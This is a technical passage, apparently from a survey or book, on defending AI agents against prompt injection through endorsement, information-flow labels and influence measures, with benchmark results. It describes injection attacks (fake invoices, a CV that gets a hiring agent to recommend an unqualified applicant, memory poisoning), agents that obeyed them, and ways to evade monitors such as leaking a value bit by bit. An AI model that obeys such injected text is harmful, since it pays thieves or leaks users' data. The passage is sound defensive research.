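Contextual integrity relies on social norms, which users rarely state in full and sometimes disagree about. One business might accept a change of bank account emailed from a supplier's usual address, while another requires a phone call. The assistant can't tell from the email which rule Alice's business follows.

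## When may output derived from untrusted text be trusted?

An email may be the only place where Alice's assistant can find a new supplier's account number. A harness that tracks labels must then either refuse the payment or deliberately relabel the number as trusted. This relabelling is called endorsement, which Cecchetti describes in a dissertation as treating an input as more trusted than its source. Endorsement lets the assistant act on the number but doesn't make the number correct, so the payment is safe only if there was a good reason to endorse it and an attacker couldn't influence that decision.

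### Robust and transparent relabelling

The equivalent operation for secrets is declassification, which relaxes a confidentiality label so that more people may read the data. Languages that track labels often include both operations, as Askarov and Myers explain in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011).

The theory began with secrets. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust declassification*, required that an attacker who can alter part of a system should not be able to use this to learn more than the system meant to release. Let $O(s,a)$ be what the attacker sees when the secret is $s$ and the attacker's input is $a$. In a form close to the one Arden and colleagues use, the condition is

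$$O(s_1,a_1)=O(s_2,a_1) \iff O(s_1,a_2)=O(s_2,a_2).$$

A release is robust if, whenever one input doesn't let the attacker tell two secrets apart, no other input does either. In the earlier example, Alice's assistant tells suppliers whether her bank balance covers an invoice. A $500 invoice gets a "yes" whether she has $600 or $1,200, but a $1,000 invoice gets a "yes" only if she has $1,200. The supplier controls what the answer reveals, so this release isn't robust. It would be robust if the assistant always used the amount in Alice's own order.

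Endorsement can hide this problem. Once the assistant endorses the amount in the invoice, the comparison appears to use only trusted data. *Enforcing Robust Declassification* (2004) extended robustness to programs that endorse data, but combining endorsement with declassification remained difficult. Arden and colleagues note that their definition doesn't apply to programs that endorse a value an attacker may have influenced and then declassify it.

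In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden point out that it is also dangerous to endorse data that its supplier couldn't read. For example, a password checker endorses a user's guess and compares it with the stored password. If the checker endorses a guess that the user can't read, an attacker could submit the stored password itself without knowing it. Their condition, transparent endorsement, rules this out.

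An agent could make the same mistake with sealed bids. Suppose Alice asks two suppliers for confidential quotes. The first quotes $500, and the second writes, "Our price is $10 below the lowest quote you have received." An agent that reads both emails together might record $490 as the second supplier's quote, which lets that supplier undercut a price it never saw.

Let $T(s,a)$ be the quote that the assistant records for the second supplier when the first supplier's secret quote is $s$ and the second supplier's message is $a$. Leaving out some technical conditions, transparent endorsement requires

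$$T(s_1,a_1)=T(s_1,a_2) \iff T(s_2,a_1)=T(s_2,a_2).$$

If the first quote is $500, a plain quote of $490 and the "$10 below" message both lead to a record of $490. If the first quote is $600, the plain quote still leads to a record of $490 but the message leads to one of $590, so the assistant violates the condition.

The technical report *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) derives robust declassification and transparent endorsement from one stronger property, nonmalleable information flow, and gives a type system that enforces it. Showing that a program violates any of the three can take four runs of the program, whereas two are enough for noninterference. All three limit how attackers can exploit relabelling, but none guarantees that an endorsed value is correct.

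### LLMbda's endorse operation

LLMbda, the language for writing harnesses described earlier, makes each endorsement an explicit operation that a reviewer can find in the code. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, divide each label $\ell$ into an integrity part $\ell^{\leftarrow}$ and a confidentiality part $\ell^{\rightarrow}$. When a program endorses a value labelled $\ell_v$ to a target label $\ell_t$, the result has the label

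$$pc \sqcup \langle \ell_t^{\leftarrow},\ \ell_v^{\rightarrow} \rangle,$$

where $pc$ is the label of the data that led the program to this step. The new integrity comes from the target, but the confidentiality still comes from the value, so endorsing a secret password leaves it secret. The $pc$ term makes an endorsement useless if untrusted data determined that the program would reach it. For example, if an email decides which branch a program takes, anything the program endorses in that branch remains untrusted.

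Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that endorsement can't weaken confidentiality. If two runs differ only in secret data, the probabilities of their public results remain compatible, in the sense defined earlier, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. The theorem gives no such guarantee for integrity, so an assistant that endorsed every account number it read would still satisfy it.

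One endorsement can also lead to others, because the code that the model writes may itself endorse data. Code from an untrusted conversation keeps the untrusted label, so its endorsements have no effect. But if the program has mistakenly endorsed a summary of the email, code that the model writes from that summary runs as trusted. Its endorsements then take effect, so the single mistake gives the attacker control over later endorsements.

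Garby and colleagues prevent this by marking values that have been endorsed. Generated code may not use the basic endorsement operation and has to call a wrapper instead. The wrapper stops the run if the value is already marked, and otherwise endorses and marks it. Anything computed from a marked value inherits the mark, so a program can't endorse it again. They have not yet formally defined what this guarantees for integrity.

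The wrapper wouldn't have stopped the two successful attacks on Randori, the banking agent built by Garby and colleagues. Randori endorses values taken directly from a file, but never values computed from ones it has already endorsed. Garby and colleagues argue that the user's request justifies the endorsement, because someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust the file's contents. Alice's request is similar, but she meant to trust her supplier's invoice, not whatever an attacker might put in its place.

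### Why a second model can be persuaded

A harness can base an endorsement on a fixed set of answers, a user's confirmation, a second model's opinion, or a check against an independent source.

If an answer must come from a fixed set, an attacker can choose among the options but can't add one. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts an email into one of a few categories and endorses the category for use as the subject of its reply. An attacker who changes the category does little harm. But Seip and colleagues point out that a single bit can be enough to steer an agent. If the question is whether an invoice is genuine, the attacker only needs the answer to be "yes". Restricting only the type of an answer is weaker still, since the attacker's account number has the same type as the supplier's.

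Asking the user moves the decision to someone who may know more. Alice might recognise the supplier and remember the order, but few people can recognise an account number, and frequent requests make users careless.

A second model doesn't get tired, but it has to read the value it is judging. Seip and colleagues imagine asking a model whether "termcolor" is the software package that prints coloured text. An attacker could instead supply a package name that contains the words "this is the right package", and those words could influence the model's answer. Seip and colleagues require endorsement to be robust, meaning that the candidate value can't influence the expectation or the procedure used to check it. Only the result of the match may depend on the value.

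An attacker may not need to argue if rewording or repeating a malicious note makes it look harmless. Louck (2026) tested such attacks in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, having models score an agent's stored notes from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varying the score at which the harness blocked an action. At a threshold of 75, the harness allowed every legitimate action but also 25.9% of the attacks. The only threshold that stopped every attack also stopped every legitimate action.

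### How SA-CUA checks a value

SA-CUA, the agent from Seip and colleagues that hides untrusted parts of the screen from its planning model, uses independent checks. When the planner needs a hidden value, a quarantined model reads the screen, and the harness gives the planner a variable whose contents it can't see. The planner may pass the variable to the user as part of an answer. Before it can read the variable or use it in a consequential action, it has to get the value endorsed:

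1. A component that hasn't seen the candidate value uses trusted sources to work out what the value should be. This expectation can be one value, a short list or a pattern.
2. An ordinary program puts the candidate and the expectation into a standard form and compares them.
3. If they match, the harness relabels the candidate as trusted and shows it to the planner. Otherwise, the value stays hidden.

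If $t$ is the trusted information and $E(t)$ is the set of acceptable values, the harness endorses the candidate $v$ only if

$$v \in E(t).$$

Since $E(t)$ doesn't depend on $v$, an attacker can make the check fail, for example by adding an argument to the value, but can't make it accept a value outside $E(t)$.

A narrower $E(t)$ gives more protection. If the user's task leaves a value open, such as a version number, SA-CUA can accept any value in the right format. An attacker could then choose an old version with a known flaw. Checking the number against the official list of releases would exclude invented versions but not old ones.

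The expectation can come from several places:

| Source of the expectation | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's request | An email address the user typed |
| A contact book | A colleague's username |
| The planning model's own knowledge | The address of a well-known software project |
| A curated register | A package in Ubuntu's archive, where an attacker can't register a name |
| An approved website | The result of a GitHub search that uses words from the user's task |

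In one test, the user asked the agent to copy the address of a plugin for the text editor Vim from a forum thread and download it. The thread gave the author's name as "tpepe" instead of "tpope". The address the model remembered didn't match the thread's, so the check failed. The agent then confirmed the remembered address with GitHub and downloaded the real plugin.

GitHub is an imperfect authority because anyone can publish there. Seip and colleagues accept it because, for some tasks, there is nowhere else to check.

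A command needs more than one comparison, so a program splits it into parts, checks each one, and refuses anything beyond the abilities the planner declared. For example, an injected comment told the agent to stop the computer's printing service before downloading a project. SA-CUA could endorse the command to download the project but not the one to stop the service.

### How well SA-CUA works

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, which writes its whole plan before it sees the screen. These are the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planning model:

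| Type of task | Attacks that succeeded against the unprotected agent | Tasks completed by the unprotected agent | Tasks completed by CaMeL-CUA | Tasks completed by SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The injection is separate from the task | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| The injection poses as a step the task requires | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| The injection replaces a value the task needs | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
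| No attack, desktop programs | Not applicable | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| No attack, websites | Not applicable | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL-CUA or SA-CUA with either this model or GPT-5.6-Luna. SA-CUA completed far more tasks than CaMeL-CUA, but without attacks it completed just over half as many as the unprotected agent. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it used 4.2 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, after adjusting for the lower price of repeated text.

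Endorsement seems to account for only a small part of this protection, because hiding untrusted text stopped most of these attacks without it. In another version, Seip and colleagues removed the endorsement tools, let the planner read the quarantined model's answers directly and stopped blocking clicks on hidden regions. Attacks succeeded in 3.8% of the tasks where the injection replaced a value and 1.5% of those where it was disguised as a required step. The attackers also had to write their injections without seeing the user's request, so the result of zero is weaker evidence than the argument about $E(t)$.

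A strong model may resist such attacks without this architecture. On ten of the harder tasks, Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's default safeguards resisted every attack and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a confidential sales report to someone impersonating a colleague.

Email was SA-CUA's weakest area. When the injection replaced a value in an email task, SA-CUA completed 8% of tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna. CaMeL-CUA completed none. In some of these tasks, as in Alice's, the agent has to collect invoices from named suppliers while an impostor writes from a domain that differs by one letter. A trusted file lists the suppliers' real addresses, and SA-CUA can use it to reveal only emails from those addresses. The agent failed many of the email tasks because they were long and it had trouble endorsing the values it needed.

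SA-CUA also refuses requests that depend too much on what is on the screen. If a user says "follow the instructions on screen", the agent has nothing trusted to compare the instructions with, so a classifier prompts the user to be more specific. The user doesn't have to name each value, but has to describe it well enough for the agent to check it.

### Notes that need two sources

Endorsement is harder when an agent stores untrusted text and acts on it weeks later. Louck describes three ways in which the text can lose its untrusted label. The agent may summarise a web page, so that the summary looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may repeat text that an attacker supplied. An attacker may also plant several notes that appear to confirm one another.

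Louck's system, TMA-NM, records each note's source when the agent saves it, and applies the low-water-mark rule described earlier to anything derived from the note. The agent may use an untrusted value in a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted principals confirm the value or the user authorises the action. For a payment, the two principals might be a company's internal register and a bank. Web pages giving the same account number would not count, however many there were. A user's authorisation covers one tool, value and amount, and works only once.

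Louck presents TMA-NM's rule as a form of nonmalleable information flow, but the rule depends on who confirms a value, whereas transparent endorsement depends on whether the value's supplier could read it.

To test the rule, Louck modelled an agent with three memory slots and up to two sessions. A model checker, which explores every state a model can reach, found no unsafe action in any of the 3,270 states. When Louck replaced the rule with one based on a note's content or on an alterable record of its derivation, the checker found an attack in which the agent saves a web page, paraphrases it and acts on it. Louck also gives a handwritten argument that the rule works for any number of notes and sessions. The proof is fairly easy because the model permits an action only when the safety condition holds. It is harder to ensure that the labels are correct from the start and that the two principals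 are independent.

In tests on eight models without a defence, direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time and attacks that disguised a note's origin 68%. A defence based on derivation records stopped the direct attacks but let through 47% of the disguised ones. TMA-NM stopped both kinds and allowed every legitimate action that two principals had confirmed. Legitimate actions without those confirmations always needed the user's approval.

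In the SAFE-Mem experiments described earlier, however, an agent with TMA-NM could not recall most of what users had asked it to remember. Louck's tests were narrower and mostly measured whether the agent could carry out a confirmed action.

### Confirming one value for one tool

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) relies on confirmation instead. The agent gets references to untrusted notes but can't read the notes themselves. If it needs to read a note or pass it to a sensitive tool, a gate displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. The user, a language model or both then accept or reject the text. An acceptance covers that exact text for one tool, and the agent can reuse the acceptance later without asking again.

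They prove two theorems about this design. Under Action Integrity, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that someone confirmed at the gate for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with the same user inputs and random choices but different untrusted notes:

$$\mathrm{DT}(\rho_1)=\mathrm{DT}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Beh}(\rho_1)=\mathrm{Beh}(\rho_2).$$

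$\mathrm{DT}$ is the record of everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and $\mathrm{Beh}$ is everything the agent did. This is noninterference, except that untrusted notes may affect the agent through what the gate displays. Jiang and colleagues verified both theorems in Lean for a single user. The theorems assume the labels are correct and the gate displays the real value, and they don't guarantee that anyone makes the right decision.

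The confirmations also don't link a tool call's arguments to one another. Suppose Alice confirms one supplier's account number for a $50 bill, and later confirms an amount of $5,000 for another supplier. The agent can then pay $5,000 to the first supplier without asking her again. TMA-NM's single-use authorisation prevents this, but Alice has to approve more payments.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's memory to steal data in a later session. Without a defence, up to 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the type of memory. No attacks succeeded when PerMIT used language models to make the gate's decisions. But even a gate that accepted everything kept the rate between 0% and 10%, so these results are weak evidence that the models decided well. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker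 could find text that makes the models decide wrongly.

PerMIT also lets users share notes. Once enough people have confirmed a note for a tool, others can use the note without confirming it themselves. In one simulated setting, Jiang and colleagues calculated that an attempt to get a malicious note accepted would succeed at most 0.896% of the time. The calculation assumes that reviewers reach a given accuracy, and the risk rises if they tend to make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might.

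### Who gets paid?

Here is how each method could provide the payee for Alice's invoice:

| Basis for endorsement | How the assistant gets the payee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | A quarantined model picks a supplier from Alice's list, and the harness uses the account number on the list | The email leads the model to pick the wrong supplier |
| Alice's confirmation | The harness shows Alice the account number and the email it came from | Alice approves a number she has no way to verify |
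| Second model's opinion | Another model reads the email and decides whether the number is genuine | The email persuades the model, or the false number looks genuine |
| Independent source, as in SA-CUA | The harness looks up the supplier Alice named and compares the two account numbers | The list is wrong, or an attacker changes the number in the email to block the payment |
| Two principals, as in TMA-NM | Alice's supplier list and the bank both confirm the number | Both got the number from the same false email |
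| Stored confirmation, as in PerMIT | Alice confirms the number once for the payment tool | The agent uses the number again for a bill Alice didn't mean to pay |

If Alice's list has one account number for the supplier, the harness can use that number and ignore the one in the email, as the Clark–Wilson procedure does. Comparing the two numbers still helps, because a mismatch may mean the supplier has changed banks or someone is attempting fraud. Endorsement is more useful when the supplier has several accounts on the list and the email determines which one to pay.

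Like the Clark–Wilson procedure, these checks on the payee don't establish that the supplier did the work.

A new supplier is harder still, because Alice has no record to compare with the email. Seip and colleagues tested a similar task, in which the user asked an agent to send $100 to Whole Foods Market and the account number appeared only on an untrusted page. The unprotected agent made the payment, but SA-CUA could not. Seip and colleagues conclude that no agent could complete the task safely under their assumptions.

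## How much influence does untrusted text have?

A harness sometimes endorses a restricted answer, such as a choice from a short list, because an email can influence that answer only slightly. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, uses information theory to measure such influence. Noninterference permits no influence at all, but a policy based on this measure could permit influence below some limit.

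Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits gained by learning $X$, and the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits that seeing $Y$ reveals about $X$.

### Contamination and suppression

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, define two measures of damage to integrity. Contamination is the information about untrusted input that reaches trusted output. If $U_{in}$ is the untrusted input, $T_{in}$ the trusted input and $T_{out}$ the trusted output, the average contamination is

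$$C = I(U_{in};\, T_{out} \mid T_{in}).$$

The condition on $T_{in}$ means that $C$ counts what the output reveals about the email to someone who already knows Alice's request.

Suppression is the trusted information that fails to reach the output. For a program that should pass on its trusted input, it is

$$CS = H(T_{in} \mid T_{out}),$$

which is how uncertain someone who sees only the output remains about the input. For a program that should compute something else, the measure is $PS = H(T_{spec} \mid T_{impl})$, where $T_{spec}$ is the correct output and $T_{impl}$ is what the program really produces.

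Suppose Alice is equally likely to tell her assistant to pay the rent on Thursday or on Friday. A stranger's email has a 50% chance of containing the word "swap", which makes the assistant choose the other day. Anyone who knows Alice's instruction and sees the payment can work out whether the email contained the word, so there is one bit of contamination. The payment alone reveals nothing about her instruction, so there is also one bit of suppression.

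Contamination and suppression can each occur alone. If the assistant pays on the right day but copies the stranger's text into the payment reference, it contaminates the payment without suppressing anything. If it ignores both Alice and the email and decides by flipping a coin, it suppresses her instruction without contaminating the payment.

Contamination is the integrity counterpart of leakage, the information about secrets that reaches public outputs. Suppression has no counterpart in secrecy, because the difference between a public output and the correct one doesn't indicate how much the output reveals about secrets. This is another reason a theory of integrity needs more than a theory of secrecy in reverse.

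Ordinary bugs cause suppression too. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program should add ten numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A version that forgets the first number suppresses one bit. A version that adds an eleventh number by mistake, which an attacker has set to 0 or 1 at random, suppresses about 0.93 bits. To isolate the attacker's share when a program should pass on its input, they compare the attacker's most and least damaging choices:

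$$CS_A = \max_{U_{in}} CS - \min_{U_{in}} CS.$$

These averages can miss serious attacks because they depend on how likely each email is. If the stranger's email always contains "swap", the assistant pays on the wrong day every time, yet contamination and suppression are both zero. Contamination is zero because there is nothing to learn about an email that never varies. Suppression is zero because anyone who knows about the swap can still work out Alice's instruction from the payment date.

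A task with only one correct output creates a similar problem. Clarkson and Schneider point out that if a program should always output 42, no implementation of it suppresses anything, because nobody was uncertain about the correct output. In the same way, if Alice's assistant should always send the same rent to the same landlord, program suppression would be zero even if it sent the money to a thief.

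### Counting what an attacker can reach

Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009) measured influence without assigning probabilities to the attacker's choices. As Clarkson and Schneider describe it, they took the logarithm of the number of outputs that the attacker can produce. In the notation used earlier, the influence of untrusted text for a trusted input $t$ is

$$\log_2 \big|\{A(t,u) : u \text{ is any untrusted text}\}\big|.$$

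The stranger who always writes "swap" now counts as having influence, because a different email would have led to a different day. Two outcomes are reachable, so the influence is one bit. For a deterministic program with its trusted input fixed, this number is also the most contamination that any distribution of emails could cause.

The count is of little use for an agent that writes free text, because it might produce almost anything. It works well when ordinary code restricts the answer. Suppose a quarantined model reads an invoice and must choose one of the four suppliers on Alice's list. Its answer has only four possible values, so

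$$C \le H(T_{out}) \le \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

This holds for every email and every model, even if the model is random. Anything the harness then computes from the choice and trusted data also contains at most two bits of information about the email.

In ordinary use, the influence may be smaller. If 70% of Alice's invoices come from one supplier and 10% from each of the other three, and the model always identifies the supplier correctly, contamination averages 1.36 bits. A security policy should still use two bits, because an attacker doesn't have to imitate the usual mix of invoices. The policy should also count failures. If the model can decline to answer, and the harness then asks Alice, there are five outcomes and the limit rises to 2.3 bits.

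Software can do these calculations for small programs. *Automatically calculating quantitative integrity measures for imperative programs* (Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, 2015) extends an existing tool to compute contamination and suppression for programs in a simple language. The calculation requires the probability of each step in the program, and nobody could list those probabilities for a language model and every possible email.

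### Putting capacity into labels

FIDES, the planner described earlier, can record in a label how much information a value could carry. Costa and colleagues order types of output by their capacity:

$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum}[a,b,c] \sqsubseteq \text{string}.$$

A bool is a yes-or-no answer, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text with no limit. Each label becomes a pair containing a security label and a type, and the harness joins the two parts separately. For example, joining $(\mathbf{T}, \text{string})$ with $(\mathbf{U}, \text{bool})$ gives $(\mathbf{U}, \text{string})$.

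When the planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about an email, the software that generates the reply restricts it to yes or no. If we leave out confidentiality, the reply's label is $(\mathbf{U}, \text{bool})$. A policy may allow a reply with this label to be used in a consequential action because the email had at most one bit of influence on it. The same policy would reject a free-text reply, whose label is $(\mathbf{U}, \text{string})$. These pairs also form a lattice, so the existing rules for combining and checking labels apply unchanged.

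However, a lattice can't add. The join of any label with itself is the same label, so

$$(\mathbf{U},\text{bool}) \sqcup (\mathbf{U},\text{bool}) = (\mathbf{U},\text{bool}).$$

If the planner asks 27 yes-or-no questions about one email and reads all the answers, the answers can encode any eight-digit account number the attacker chooses, because there are about 134 million possible sets of answers and only 100 million such numbers. The type in the label would still be bool. The attacker doesn't need to trick the planner into asking. A capable model that needs the account number to pay Alice's bill, but can't read it, might reasonably ask for one digit at a time.

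To prevent this, the harness could keep a running total of influence, which adds up as small influences on individual tokens do over a long output. Clarkson and Schneider suggest that a monitor could limit contamination while a program runs, and they show how to count it over repeated runs. In their example, a user can request chosen bits of a fixed untrusted number. The user first asks for the last bit and then for the last two. Adding the two answers gives three bits, but the user has learned only two, because the second answer includes the bit from the first. The sum is therefore a safe upper limit, though it is sometimes too high.

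A harness could give each task an allowance of, say, four bits and subtract the logarithm of the number of options each time a quarantined model answers. The allowance would have to cover all the untrusted text in the task, because if each email had its own allowance, an attacker could get more bits by sending more emails.

### What one bit can do

Even an exact count of bits doesn't measure harm. The single bit that decides whether Alice pays an emailed invoice can cost her the full amount. A summary of the same email may contain thousands of bits and do no damage if she only reads it.

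An average measure of influence can make a real threat look negligible. Suppose half of all emails are attacks, and each attack has a 1% chance of making the assistant pay a thief. Whether a theft happens reveals only about 0.005 bits about whether the email was an attack. A limit of 0.01 bits would allow this assistant, but few businesses would accept it.

The number of reachable outcomes is more useful as a count of the cases a designer has to examine. With four suppliers, the designer can check whether Alice could tolerate wrongly paying each one. If she could tolerate all four, the endorsement is safe whatever the email contains. If one outcome is unacceptable, reducing the number of bits helps only if it removes that outcome. Otherwise, the harness needs an independent check on the value. Free text allows far too many outcomes to examine, so a designer who wants to use a similar argument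 has to estimate the influence.

### Geometric Information Flow

In June 2026, Štorek and colleagues proposed such an estimate, called Geometric Information Flow (GIF). A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. GIF starts with a span of the prompt that an agent actually received, such as one sentence of an email. It then estimates how much the next token would reveal about small random changes to the span's embeddings.

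Let $U$ be those random changes, drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\tau$, and let $Y$ be the next token. The mutual information $I(U;Y)$ measures how much information flows from the span to the next token. It is close to zero when the changes barely affect the next token's probabilities and large when they shift them a lot.

Calculating $I(U;Y)$ exactly would mean averaging the model's output over every possible change. Štorek and colleagues instead replace the model, in the neighbourhood of this one prompt, with a Gaussian channel. Such a channel multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds normally distributed noise, and the information it carries has a simple formula. They choose the matrix so that a small change to the span has the same effect on the channel's output as on the model's, which gives

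$$\mathrm{GIF}(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I + \tau M), \qquad M = J^\top W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)WJ.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $p$ is the list of next-token probabilities, and $W$ is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores. $J$ records how fast that hidden state changes when the span's numbers change. $M$ is large in the directions where a small change to the span changes the output most.

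Their main theorem, which they verified in Lean, is

$$I(U;Y) \le \mathrm{GIF}(\tau) + o(\tau) \qquad \text{as } \tau \to 0,$$

where $o(\tau)$ stands for an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$. The proof has a simple core. The exact flow compares each changed output with the average over all changes. Comparing it with the output of the unchanged prompt can only give a larger number, and for small changes that number agrees with the formula.

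Computing $M$ in full is too slow for long runs, so the software estimates its overall size by sending random vectors through the model. On 150 tokens, even the crudest estimate ranked the spans of the prompt almost as the exact calculation did, with a correlation of 0.957, and the finest reached 0.988. The scores themselves had a relative error of about 36% even at the finest setting, so GIF is better at ranking spans than at measuring their influence in bits.

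### A hiring agent

Štorek and colleagues illustrate GIF with an agent that screens job applicants. The developer instructed it to recommend only people with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant's CV lists two years of JavaScript and some Python, and contains an injected instruction to recommend the applicant anyway at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys the injected instruction. For the flow into the recommendation, GIF attributes 82 bits to the injected instruction, 27 to the developer's instructions and 16 to the rest of the context.

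These bits show that the recommendation was more sensitive to the injected instruction than to the hiring criteria. They are not comparable with the two bits for choosing a supplier, since they would change with the size of $\tau$ and don't mean that the applicant could have chosen among $2^{82}$ recommendations.

Strong influence can be legitimate. An honest CV that lists ten years of Python *should* have a large effect on the recommendation. Štorek and colleagues therefore use a language model to allow or deny the proposed action. They give it the user's task, the action and the one to three most influential spans. But this model reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to persuade it, as with any other second model.

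### How well GIF finds injections

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on six open-weight models with three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections, and AgentDAM tests whether an agent discloses private data while using websites. For comparison, they reimplemented the attention-based method from *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They also tried a simpler method related to GIF, which measures only how a span affects the score of the token the model produced.

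Each method ranked the tokens in the prompt by their influence on an action. A run's score was the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the injection or the private data. The table gives the probability that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each cell, the first figure uses the top 5 tokens and the second the top 50.

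| Benchmark | GIF | Simpler gradient method | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.75, 0.91 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.56, 0.84 |
| MSB | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.53, 0.76 |
| AgentDAM | 0.64, 0.75 | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.54, 0.57 |

GIF clearly beat attention on average, although attention did better for one model, Gemma 4 31B, on AgentDojo. The simpler gradient method came within 0.03 of GIF in every cell, so the theory behind GIF seems to contribute little to detection. The test was easier than real use because the scoring program knew which tokens were the injection.

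A more realistic test used judges, the language models that allow or deny actions. Four judges performed 0.97 to 1.22 times as well when shown only the most influential spans as when shown the whole run. Showing one span reduced judges' token use by 63% to 73% on AgentDojo and MSB. When shown three spans, a small model, Qwen 3 8B, matched GPT-5.5 on those two benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost. This makes GIF attractive as a cheap way to select the text a judge sees.

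GIF can also reveal influence that a benchmark misses. In one AgentDojo run, an injection contained an instruction to send the text of a particular email to the attacker's address. The agent wrote to that address but sent details of a calendar event instead. AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure because the content was wrong. GIF traced 31% of the flow into the recipient's address to the injection.

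The calculation needs access to a model's internals, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models. Štorek and colleagues tried a small substitute, using Qwen 3 0.6B to analyse runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B, which are up to 200 times larger. No measure of the judge's performance changed by more than 0.9 percentage points.

### Why a low score is not a guarantee

GIF's theorem covers small changes to the prompt that the agent received, and Štorek and colleagues state that they don't analyse arbitrary changes. But an attacker writes whatever sentence works best, rather than slightly changing the embedding of an existing one. A model that is insensitive to small changes in one email may respond very differently to another email.

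The harness scores the email that arrived, so the attacker's sentence will be in the prompt when GIF examines it. This helps only if successful injections score highly, and the formula suggests that some may not. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, with probability $p$ for the attacker's choice. When $\tau$ is small, the term $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ makes the scores proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model is undecided but only 0.0001 when $p$ is 99.99%. An injection that makes the attacker's account number almost certain may therefore have a tiny score, because no *small* change to it would alter the outcome.

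This problem lowers the scores of all spans for that token together, so the injection can still rank first. That may be why GIF does well in tests that use rankings. Letting the harness trust any email that scores below a fixed limit would be much riskier, because the most effective injections could be among those emails.

The same caution applies to scores of zero. In one example, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment that mentioned a neighbour's name but not their address. GIF assigned the address zero flow, whereas an attention method assigned it 9%. The theorem supports only the conclusion that slightly changing the address would not have noticeably changed the comment, which is weaker than Štorek and colleagues' claim that GIF can certify that nothing flowed.

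Using a small substitute weakens the guarantee further, because the theorem then bounds the flow through the small model, which didn't choose the action. The good results in the transfer test suggest that GIF often picks up features that many models respond to, such as an account number that appears in both the email and the payment. But an attacker could download the same small model and search for wording that scores low on it and still works on the larger one. The benchmarks' attackers had no reason to try this.

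A high score is therefore a good reason to stop and ask Alice, but a low score doesn't justify removing the untrusted label from a payment while the email remains in the context.

### Removing the text as well as the label

A safer approach is to use an estimate of influence to decide which text to delete. Costa and colleagues describe such a method by Siddiqui and colleagues. It looks for the messages that influenced a model's response, then regenerates the response from only those messages. The new response can have a more permissive label because the model did not receive the other messages.

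The method can be slow because it has to try different subsets. Zhong and colleagues estimate that even its faster version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. It also labels only the response. An agent needs rules for how labels pass through later tool calls, and the method doesn't specify them.

RTBAS, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, chooses what to delete before the model responds:

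1. A screener marks the parts of the context that seem relevant to the next step.
2. The harness joins the labels of those parts.
3. It hides every part whose label is more restrictive than the result.
4. The model proposes a tool call from what remains, and the call gets the joined label.
5. If the tool's policy doesn't accept that label, the harness asks the user.

This lets the assistant pay Alice's rent, which the low-water-mark policy blocked after the assistant had opened an unrelated email. The screener should mark the email as irrelevant to the rent, so the harness hides the email and the payment counts as trusted.

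Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that names the relevant parts, and the other is a small neural network that uses attention scores from OPT-125m, a small open model. They trained the network on 40 AgentDojo test cases, and it was right 81% of the time on data it hadn't seen. Attention scores didn't cleanly separate relevant from irrelevant data. When agents used Claude, 44% of the scores for data that a tool call depended on fell below 0.2, as did most of the scores for irrelevant data.

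An error rate of 19% is much less alarming in RTBAS than it would be if the harness merely removed labels. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an attacker called Mallory sends the user a small payment whose description contains an instruction to send Mallory $100. If the screener wrongly marks the description as irrelevant, the harness hides it and the model can't obey it. If the screener marks it as relevant, any $100 payment the model then proposes is untrusted, and the user has to approve it.

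Zhong and colleagues conclude that the screener's mistakes can make the agent less useful but can't compromise security. This is nearly right, but the screener also reads the untrusted text, so an email can influence what it selects. With only trusted and untrusted labels, the harness hides either all of the untrusted text or none of it. An attacker who controls that choice can delay the payment by making the harness ask Alice about her rent, but can't redirect the payment without her approval.

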